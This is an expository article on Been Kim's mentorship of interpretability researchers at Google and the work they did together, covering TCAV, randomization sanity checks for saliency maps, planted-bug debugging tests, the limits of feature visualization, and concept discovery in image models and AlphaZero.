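# Been Kim's mentorship of interpretability researchers at Google Brain and Google DeepMind

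## Who worked with Been Kim, and in what role

Been Kim is a computer scientist who works on interpretability, the study of how to help people understand what machine-learning models do. According to the host who introduced her Stanford guest lecture, *Model Interpretability & Editing* (Kim, 2023), she studied mechanical engineering at Seoul National University before a computer science PhD at MIT, which she finished in 2015. She later joined Google Brain, a research group that Google merged into Google DeepMind in 2023. The TWIML podcast interview *Studying Machine Intelligence with Been Kim* (2022) lists her as a staff research scientist. By December 2025, her website listed her as a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind.

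Julius Adebayo, Amirata Ghorbani, Chih-Kuan Yeh, Lisa Schut, Robert Geirhos and John Hewitt all published with Kim early in their careers. Some were residents or interns at Google at the time, and others were colleagues with doctorates from elsewhere. The joint work reflects two of Kim's interests. On her website, Kim describes building tools that help people communicate with models, "and tools to criticize them". She adds that the language they use should consist of concepts that make sense to everyone, whatever they know about machine learning.

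### Testing explanations

In 2017, researchers mostly used one of two arguments to claim that a system was interpretable. Either they showed that it was useful in some application and inferred that people must understand it, or they declared a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists, and optimised within that class. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that both arguments rest on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". That notion gave researchers no way to compare a model that relies on a few features with one that relies on a few typical examples.

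They trace the need for explanations to what they call incompleteness, which means that people cannot fully write down what they want from a system. An engineer cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a bank's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode. An explanation gives people a chance to notice what the formal objective left out. People don't need explanations from a postal sorting machine, because its mistakes do little harm or because they trust it after long use.

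Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three kinds of evaluation, at falling cost:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts the explanation in front of its intended users doing their real task, for instance doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they do it better.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. The experimenter might show them an input and an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output.
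- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a numerical proxy such as sparsity. It suits model classes that earlier experiments with people have already validated.

The common rule is that a claim should match its evaluation, so a researcher who says a method helps doctors should test it with doctors or on tasks close to their work.

This scheme mainly evaluates whether an explanation helps a person. It is less useful for judging whether the explanation is true of the model, and people can find a picture convincing even when it has little to do with the network behind it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer, Kim and colleagues tested for this problem by scrambling a network's learned weights and checking whether its explanations changed.

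Kim has kept this priority in her teaching. In the slides for *Interpretability*, a summer-school tutorial (Kim, 2021), she wrote that more methods are "not what we need", and she put cautions and evaluation ahead of methods on the agenda. In the Stanford lecture, she described two projects that changed course because the researchers checked their tools. In 2018, her group was writing a different paper when it noticed that explanations from a trained and an untrained network looked the same, and it first suspected a bug. A later group wanted to find where a language model stores ethical knowledge, but it ran a sanity check on the locating method first and ended up writing another paper. She told the students to take it as a bad sign if they liked a result very much.

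### Explaining through concepts

Kim's other interest began with a complaint about feature attribution, the family of methods that score how much each part of an input mattered to a model's output. For images, these methods produce a saliency map, usually from derivatives that measure how much the score for a class such as "zebra" would rise if a pixel changed slightly. Each map covers one image and scores only its pixels, so someone who wants to know whether the network relies on stripes has to look through many maps and guess.

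Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The method lets a user test directly whether a concept, such as stripes, affects a model's predictions. It is post hoc, meaning that it explains a trained model without changing it.

1. The analyst collects images that show the concept, say striped objects, and a set of random images. As few as 30 concept images were enough in one of the experiments.
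2. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. Each image becomes a list of numbers, one for each neuron in the layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector (CAV), written v.
4. For each image x of the class under study, here zebras, the analyst computes how fast the zebra score rises when the activations move a little way along v. With f(x) for the activations and h for the function that turns them into the zebra score, this sensitivity is

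   S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images whose sensitivity is positive:

   TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra images)

In an invented example, the layer has two neurons, the striped direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), and four zebra images have gradients (2, 1), (1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The first image's sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, and the other three are 0.2, −0.2 and 1.1. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so the image at 0.2 counts as much as the image at 2.0.

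Step 3 can mislead because a classifier will find some direction for any set of pictures, even a meaningless set. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and apply a t-test to the resulting scores. They discard the concept if they cannot rule out an average score of 0.5. For zebras, the concept "dotted" received a high score in one layer but failed the test.

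To check the TCAV scores, the researchers wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, varying how often the caption was wrong. A network that relied on captions should do badly on pictures without them, so testing on uncaptioned pictures gave an approximate measure of what each network used. The TCAV scores closely matched this measure. The researchers then showed 50 online workers saliency maps for two of the networks and asked how much the picture and the caption had mattered. The workers correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

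That result counts against saliency maps, but the experiment did not test the two methods in the same way. The workers judged only saliency maps, while the researchers compared the TCAV scores with the answer themselves. By the standard of Doshi-Velez and Kim, the experiment supports the claim that TCAV tracks what a network uses, but leaves open whether lay people understand it better than saliency maps. The closest the team came to a user test was with a model that grades diabetic eye disease. TCAV gave a relatively high score to one type of aneurysm in mild cases, though doctors associate it with a more severe grade, and the model often graded mild cases too high. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

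TCAV also requires users to choose the concepts, and they may not think of the right ones. Kim and colleagues listed discovering concepts automatically as future work, and both Ghorbani and Yeh worked on this during internships at Google.

### Residents, interns and colleagues

The most direct accounts of Kim's mentorship are in two doctoral theses. In the Oxford thesis *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) thanks Kim for mentorship "during my internship and beyond", and also thanks the Deep Understanding team at Google Brain. Schut credits Yarin Gal, the thesis supervisor, with teaching Schut how to do research, and thanks four members of Gal's group for mentorship and Ulrich Paquet for hosting Schut at DeepMind.

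Peter Hase, who wrote the other thesis, belongs alongside the six because he explicitly names Kim as a supervisor. His University of North Carolina thesis, *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models* (Hase, 2024), lists five internship supervisors: Asma Ghandeharioun, Kim, Sarah Wiegreffe, Peter Clark and Srinivasan Iyer. Hase calls the internships short visits and reserves special thanks for his PhD adviser, Mohit Bansal. Ghandeharioun and Bansal also coauthored Hase's paper with Kim, so at least three senior people worked on it.

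The evidence for Adebayo, Ghorbani and Yeh is drier. Adebayo and colleagues state in a footnote that the saliency-map work took place during the Google AI Residency Program, a research training scheme. The team included Kim, Justin Gilmer, Michael Muelly, Ian Goodfellow and Moritz Hardt, and the footnote does not identify any of them as a mentor. Adebayo continued to write with Kim until 2022, the year of Adebayo's MIT thesis under Hal Abelson, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022). Their publishing relationship is the longest of the six.

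*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) states that Ghorbani, then at Stanford, did the work "while interning at Google Brain", but it names no supervisor. Kim and James Wexler were the two authors from Google, and Kim is listed last, a position that machine-learning papers often give to the senior researcher. This suggests that Kim supervised the project but does not confirm it.

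Yeh's case is better documented. According to Yeh's personal website, Yeh interned at Google from June to October 2019 and worked on formalising the "completeness" of concept-based explanations, roughly how much of a model's accuracy a given set of concepts can recover. Yeh names Kim, Sercan Arik, Chun-Liang Li and Thomas Pfister as partners in that work. Pradeep Ravikumar, Yeh's PhD adviser at Carnegie Mellon, also co-wrote the paper. Yeh interned at Google again in 2021, with a different group and on a different subject.

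Geirhos and Hewitt appear to be colleagues of Kim's, and there is no public evidence that she supervised either of them. Google Research's staff profile *Robert Geirhos* lists him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind in Toronto who previously worked in the laboratories of Felix Wichmann, Matthias Bethge and Wieland Brendel at Tübingen. Wichmann confirms in *Tuebingen alumnus Robert Geirhos receives 2023 ELLIS PhD Award* that Geirhos had his doctorate and the Google post by December 2023. Hewitt is an assistant professor at Columbia and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, with a Stanford PhD under Christopher Manning and Percy Liang. Hewitt interned at Google AI in 2020–21 and at DeepMind in 2022, but an earlier CV by Hewitt names Vincent Zhao and Kelvin Guu as the hosts at Google AI, and Aida Nematzadeh and Adhiguna Kuncoro as the hosts at DeepMind, rather than Kim.

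| Person | Role when working with Kim | Dates | Subjects of joint papers | Other supervisors, advisers and senior partners | Source for the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julius Adebayo | Google AI resident, later MIT PhD student | Joint papers 2017–2022 | Tests of saliency maps (2017, 2018); explanations as debugging tools (2020); unknown spurious correlations (2022) | Hal Abelson (PhD) | Adebayo and colleagues |
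| Amirata Ghorbani | Intern, Google Brain | Paper 2019; internship undated | Automatic discovery of concepts (2019) | James Zou, James Wexler (coauthors) | Ghorbani and colleagues |
| Chih-Kuan Yeh | Research intern, Google | June–October 2019 | Completeness of concepts (2020) | Arik, Li, Pfister (Google); Pradeep Ravikumar (PhD) | Yeh |
| Lisa Schut | Intern | Paper 2023; internship undated | Chess concepts from AlphaZero (2023) | Yarin Gal (PhD); Ulrich Paquet (host at DeepMind) | Schut |
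| Robert Geirhos | Colleague, research scientist | Joint papers 2023–2026 | Reliability of feature visualizations (2023); new words for model concepts (2025, 2026) | Wichmann, Bethge, Brendel (earlier laboratories) | Google Research |
| John Hewitt | Colleague, visiting researcher | Joint papers 2025–2026 | New words for model concepts (2025, 2026); interpretability through dialogue with models (2025) | Christopher Manning, Percy Liang (PhD) | Hewitt |
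| Peter Hase | Intern | Paper 2023; internship undated | Locating and editing facts in language models (2023) | Asma Ghandeharioun (internship); Mohit Bansal (PhD) | Hase |

Author lists and acknowledgements show that these people met, worked on the same problem and, in two cases, expressed gratitude. This is weak evidence of influence, because acknowledgements tend to be generous and students seldom write in a thesis that they learned little from a host.

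It is also hard to tell from them who influenced whom. Ghorbani had published an attack on saliency maps with Abubakar Abid and James Zou in 2017, which Kim and colleagues cited in the TCAV paper, so Ghorbani already had reason to distrust such maps before interning with Kim. Hase credits Cynthia Rudin, a mentor from his undergraduate years, with giving him the confidence to go into research. Rudin had also written with Kim on interpretable models in 2014, when Kim was a doctoral student, and may have influenced both.

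These researchers also dealt with each other directly. Schut thanks Geirhos among the people at Google Brain and Hewitt among those at DeepMind. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues thank Schut for discussion and feedback. Of all these acknowledgements, only Schut's mentions what Kim taught, and only briefly: "You taught me so much about interpretability".

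## Controlled tests of whether explanations can be trusted

Explanations of a trained network are hard to check because nobody knows what the correct explanation is. Kim and her coauthors therefore created cases in which they knew at least part of the answer. They erased what a network had learned, or trained it to make a particular mistake, and then checked whether its explanations changed.

### Scrambling weights and labels

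An edge detector outlines sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no neural network or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps of the same image. A viewer who sees an object outlined in a saliency map may conclude that the network recognised it, even if the map only traces edges. The two randomization tests of 2018 check for this problem.

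The first test scrambles the weights, the numbers that a network adjusts during training:

1. The researchers computed a saliency map for a picture with a trained network.
2. They replaced the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and computed the map again.
3. They moved down layer by layer until no learned weights remained. In Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, this took 17 steps.
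4. They measured how similar each new map was to the original.

They also randomized one layer at a time while keeping the others intact, with similar results.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If explanations of CT scans stayed the same after someone assigned the diagnoses at random, they could not show how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

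The researchers compared maps using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels by importance. They calculated it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values. They also compared the directions of edges in the maps and used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise.

| Method | How it produces a map | Result |
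|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark whole regions | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but drops negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps | Failed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
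| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one | Mixed |

Guided Backprop maps hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. For a network that estimates a patient's age from a hand X-ray, the trained network's maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of a fully random one.

An invented model with two input pixels, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows how the mixed results came about. For an input of (10, 0.1) and learned weights (3, −1), the gradient map is (3, −1) and the gradient × input map is (30, −0.1). With random weights (−0.5, 2), the maps become (−0.5, 2) and (−5, 0.2). The gradient then ranks the second pixel higher, but gradient × input still gives the first, brighter pixel a score of much larger magnitude, with its sign reversed. In the real experiments, too, the signs became random almost at once, but the shape of a bird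 remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, so someone judging by eye could miss the difference.

The researchers also worked out why edges appear in the gradient of a network with a single convolutional layer. In such a network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neurons around it are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge stands out even if the weights are random. They suggested, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

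### Objections to the randomization tests

Two maps may also look alike because the images contain only one thing to highlight. MNIST, one of the datasets Adebayo and colleagues used, consists of handwritten digits on a blank background. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the 2018 tests therefore confuse the effect of the method with the effect of the task. The label test seems open to the same objection, since a network has to use the digit even to memorise a random label for it.

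Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not single out. In one task, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only one photograph determined the label. The trained network's maps covered just the espresso, while the random network's maps covered both. This held for Guided Backprop as well as for the plain gradient, so both methods passed the test.

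Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, and their evidence is mainly example maps. But they show that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks, so the 2018 results are not enough to reject it for every purpose. They also worry that a test both methods pass is too weak to help anyone choose between them.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to using the randomization test to rank methods. They blurred the regions that a map marked as important and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backprop did substantially better than the plain gradient by this measure, although it had ranked lower under randomization.

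They gave two reasons for the conflict. The first is that the similarity measure rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Pure noise has no covariance with anything, so the factor falls almost to zero, and a meaningless map appears to react strongly to the scrambling. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, which helps them pass.

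The second reason is that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, scrambling the layers above them cannot make the output depend on the grass, so a faithful map should leave the patch blank both before and after scrambling. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past the scrambled layer, so their outputs change less than expected.

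This second argument is strong against scores from the early steps of the test. It is weaker against scores from the last step, when no layer has any learned weights left, because Guided Backprop maps changed little even then. Adebayo and colleagues had presented their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Both objections are weaker against that modest reading than against a ranking of methods.

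### Planting faults for people to find

Engineers rarely need to detect that someone has replaced all of a network's weights. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, therefore turned to more ordinary faults, or bugs, and grouped them by where they enter:

- Data contamination is a fault in the training data, such as wrong labels or a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in training but has nothing to do with the task.
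- Model contamination is a fault in the weights, for instance when a coding error resets some of them.
- Test-time contamination means that the network receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

The team planted a spurious correlation by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then sorted empty backgrounds into sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. Most of the 15 attribution methods highlighted the background. Compared with an ideal map that marked only the background, 13 methods' maps had SSIM scores between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. A looser standard, built partly from each method's own map of the bare background, gave scores from 0.78 to 0.98.

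The methods did worse at revealing wrong training labels. The team flipped 10% of the labels, then compared maps of the same image from networks trained with its correct label and networks trained with its incorrect one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps showed little sign of the error. Maps from Guided Backprop and related methods again barely changed when the team reset the upper layers.

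The team also tested the maps on people, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had urged. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and saliency maps from three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Median ratings were 3 or 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for the one that relied on backgrounds. Some participants would still have sold the latter. They firmly rejected models with the other bugs, but mostly because they saw wrong predictions and rarely because of the maps. Adebayo and colleagues noted that people know what dogs look like and might use the maps more in an unfamiliar field.

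In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew which shortcut to look for, but an engineer usually does not. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted three signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

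To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had put in other age groups and counted how often the answer switched to "pre-puberty". They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if none of the three signals had this effect more than 10% of the time. They then used SSIM to compare the saliency maps. For the tag in hand X-rays, the average scores were:

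| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map of the tag (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal networks' maps of an untagged image (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious and normal networks' maps of a tagged image (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

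SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the picture. Guided Backprop, which had failed in 2018, was the best at highlighting a tag that the network used, a result that fits Binder's objection. It was also the most likely to highlight the tag for a network that ignored it.

The middle row represents an engineer who has only untagged images and does not know about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. Their numbers clearly support this only for Guided Backprop. By their own rule of thumb, a score between 0.2 and 0.4 means weak similarity, so the other methods' maps did change. Still, a changed map of an untagged image cannot point to the tag, and an engineer who has only the faulty network has nothing to compare the map with.

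TCAV had a similar limit. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them in the concepts they tested, but it missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores of the spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the saliency maps.

The team then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. It warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the most influential training images or, in a control condition, only the predictions.

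Without a warning, people gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 when shown any of the explanations and 4 when shown only predictions. The explanations made them a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. With a warning, only those who used TCAV rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2. The original TCAV experiments lacked this comparison with users, which favours TCAV only for people who already know what to look for.

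*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that puts all types of explanation on a common scale. It concludes, more optimistically, that some may be able to detect spurious correlations that the user does not know about.

### Feature visualizations and the location of facts

A feature visualization, unlike a saliency map, is meant to show what a single unit of a network responds to in general. A program makes one by starting from random noise and adjusting the image until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Kim and colleagues showed that someone who controls a network can make these images misleading while barely changing how the network behaves on ordinary photographs.

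They also checked an unaltered network, Inception-V1. If the image synthesized for the "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does. They measured this similarity on a scale where 0 is the typical result for two photographs of different classes and 1 is the result for two of the same class. The synthesized images scored about 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that the network processed a synthesized cat image no more like a cat photograph than it would a photograph of something else. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the lowest layers would be harmless, but the mismatch in the middle layers matters because researchers had used such images to argue that those layers detect parts of objects. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Geirhos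 had the idea for this check "based on discussions" with Kim, who gave guidance throughout the project.

The theoretical part asks how much anyone could learn from a feature visualization, even a perfect one. Treat the unit as a function f that gives an activation f(x) for each image x. The visualization supplies the images with the highest and lowest activation, and the values f_max and f_min at those two points. A user who ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint will be wrong by at most

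(f_max − f_min) ÷ 2

For a unit that ranges from 0 to 1, that is an error of at most 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no way of reading the visualization can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any rule the user adopts, there is another function with the same highest and lowest points for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The result holds even if the user knows that the function is convex, but not for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

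This worst-case result means that feature visualizations can't be guaranteed to be reliable for a network the user knows nothing else about, but they may be much more reliable for a particular trained network. The researchers still consider feature visualizations useful for suggesting hypotheses, though not for confirming them.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2023), tested whether causal tracing helps researchers choose where to edit a language model. Causal tracing is a method for finding where a model stores a fact such as "Paris is in France". The analyst adds noise to the word "Paris" so that the model loses the answer, restores the original activations in one place, and measures how far the probability of "France" recovers. Earlier researchers had used such results to decide which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts known to GPT-J,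 a model with 6 billion parameters, and compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit there. The correlation was −0.13 at the layer that editors used by default and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. For other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, tracing explained at most another 3.2%. Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong, since it may correctly show where information is stored without showing where to intervene. But many studies had confirmed a location by editing it, and their evidence now looks weaker.

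### Random baselines for newer methods

Researchers have since applied the randomization tests beyond the original image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted both tests to networks that locate objects in a picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the layer-by-layer test to check the maps of a new type of image classifier.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the worry to methods now common for language models. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions.

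One of the newer methods is the probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from a network's activations. The paper reports that when a version of the language model BERT with random weights was given 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe could still predict to some extent whether a review was positive. A random network's activations still carry some information about the words it received, so a probe can pick up sentiment that the network never computed. Another newer method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper cites a study in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in random networks.

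The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on randomized versions of the network and check whether the trained one gives a clearly stronger result. With B random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. Where full randomization is too crude, researchers can reset one block of layers or use a partly trained network to test more specifically what training added.

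However, the paper calls this a low bar. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well, and comparing them with a random baseline cannot show which one is correct.

Some researchers treat such comparisons as a condition for using a method. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which describes a method for interpreting a model's neurons, requires nine checks for each new model. Two compare the result with what chance or arithmetic alone would produce, and if either fails, the researcher should not interpret the neurons. One of these two follows the test against random image sets that Kim and colleagues built into TCAV.

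A failed check is good evidence that a method does not suit the task, provided the correct explanation should have changed. A pass is much weaker evidence that the method is suitable. Binder's argument implies that a program drawing random noise would pass the weight test. Geirhos and colleagues compare a sanity check to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but cannot rule out a problem that a blood test would find. A pass also does not mean that people can use the explanation. SmoothGrad maps changed substantially in the 2018 label test, as they should, but the people who used them in the 2022 study did not reject the faulty model even after a warning.

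## Finding concepts in models and teaching them to people

TCAV requires the user to supply the concepts, so Ghorbani and Yeh tried to get them from the network itself in their projects with Kim. Her later work with Schut, Geirhos and Hewitt dealt with concepts that people may have no word for.

### Sorting pieces of images into concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues set three requirements for a concept. An example of it should mean something to a person on its own, its examples should look alike, and the network should need it to recognise the class. Their method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), searches for such concepts without human labels:

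1. The program takes 50 images of one class, such as police vans, and cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 pieces to capture objects, parts and textures.
2. It resizes every piece to the network's usual input size, runs it through the network and records the activations at a late layer.
3. It groups pieces with similar activations and drops those far from the centre of their group. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so it forms a group, while a patch of grass from a single picture drops out.
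4. It computes a TCAV score for each group, using the pieces as the concept's examples.

The team applied ACE to 100 classes in Inception-V3. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle mattered but the asphalt did not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers then checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. A TCAV user might never have thought to test for jerseys.

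Thirty people then tried to spot the odd one out among six image pieces. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. In a second test, participants saw four pieces of one concept beside four random pieces from the same class, and chose the concept's pieces as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time. They agreed less about what the concept was. When asked to describe it in one word, 56% on average gave the most common answer or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

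To check that the network used these concepts, the researchers added and removed them in 1,000 new images. Adding the five highest-scoring concepts recovered about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right. The team also scattered pieces of the top four concepts at random over a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network hardly needed the parts to be in the right places, since it still named the class correctly more than 80% of the time. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

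### Measuring whether the concepts are enough

ACE scores each concept separately, so a list of ten high-scoring concepts could still omit much of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for the whole list. They measure how closely the activations for each part of the input match each concept's vector, and discard everything else at that layer. A small extra network tries to rebuild the layer from these measurements, and the rest of the original network makes its prediction from the result. The completeness of the list is

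η = (A_concepts − A_random) ÷ (A_model − A_random)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable this way, A_model is the accuracy of the original network and A_random is the accuracy of guessing. Suppose that a network with two classes is right 90% of the time, and 82% of the time when it has only the concepts. Completeness is then (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.8.

The score also detects concepts that matter only in combination. For example, a network might answer "yes" when exactly one of two features is present, with each feature appearing independently in half of the images. Knowing whether one of the features is present doesn't help predict the answer, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0, while the two together have a completeness of 1. TCAV could miss both concepts, because strengthening either feature makes "yes" more likely in some images and less likely in others.

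To divide the credit among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues used Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. Their version, ConceptSHAP, considers every order in which the concepts could join the list and averages what each one adds when it joins. For m concepts, the credit of concept i is

s_i = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m!] × [η(S and i) − η(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts and |S| is the number of concepts in S. If stripes alone have a completeness of 0.6, grass alone 0.4 and the two together 0.8, stripes add 0.6 when they come first and 0.4 when they come second, so their credit is 0.5. Grass gets the average of 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.3. The credits add up to 0.8, as the rule guarantees. In the "exactly one" example, each concept gets 0.5, though neither is any use alone.

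The team then searched for a set of concept vectors with high completeness. The search also rewards vectors that closely match a group of image parts, and penalises vectors that resemble each other. Without these criteria, a set could be complete and still make no sense to people.

The researchers tested the search on artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, of which only five determined the labels. Twenty people looked at the image parts closest to each discovered concept and named the shape they had in common. They found all five relevant shapes with the new method but only three on average with ACE, although they agreed with each other on 4.6 of ACE's five concepts. ACE's concepts were easy to recognise, but some were irrelevant to the labels, which an odd-one-out test like the one from 2019 could not have revealed. The comparison was small, with eight people for each method,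 and used a dataset built for the purpose.

Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Adding five fragments of blunt criticism, such as "wasting my time", to each review lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103. Fragments of a milder negative concept lowered it only to 0.364, yet this concept received slightly more credit (0.306 against 0.280). Yeh and colleagues suggest that it detects weakly negative reviews that the blunt concept misses.

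### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

In these studies, a person had to recognise the concept at the end. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not yet have. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations.

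For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with a worse one that it had considered. They looked for a direction v, in the activations of one layer, along which the chosen continuation scored at least as high at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every step t

Here z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations at step t of the chosen and the worse continuation, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Keeping this sum small sets most of the entries to zero, so the concept involves few neurons. A working version also has to exclude the zero vector, which satisfies every inequality. For a plan meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The optimisation problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is best only among its neighbours.

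The search produced many vectors, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help this student more than random positions from AlphaZero's games do. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
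- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in the network's activations, using first AlphaZero's games and then games between people. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1% of those left.

The novelty filter shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than the sample of human games, so some player may already have thought of it.

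Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
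|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

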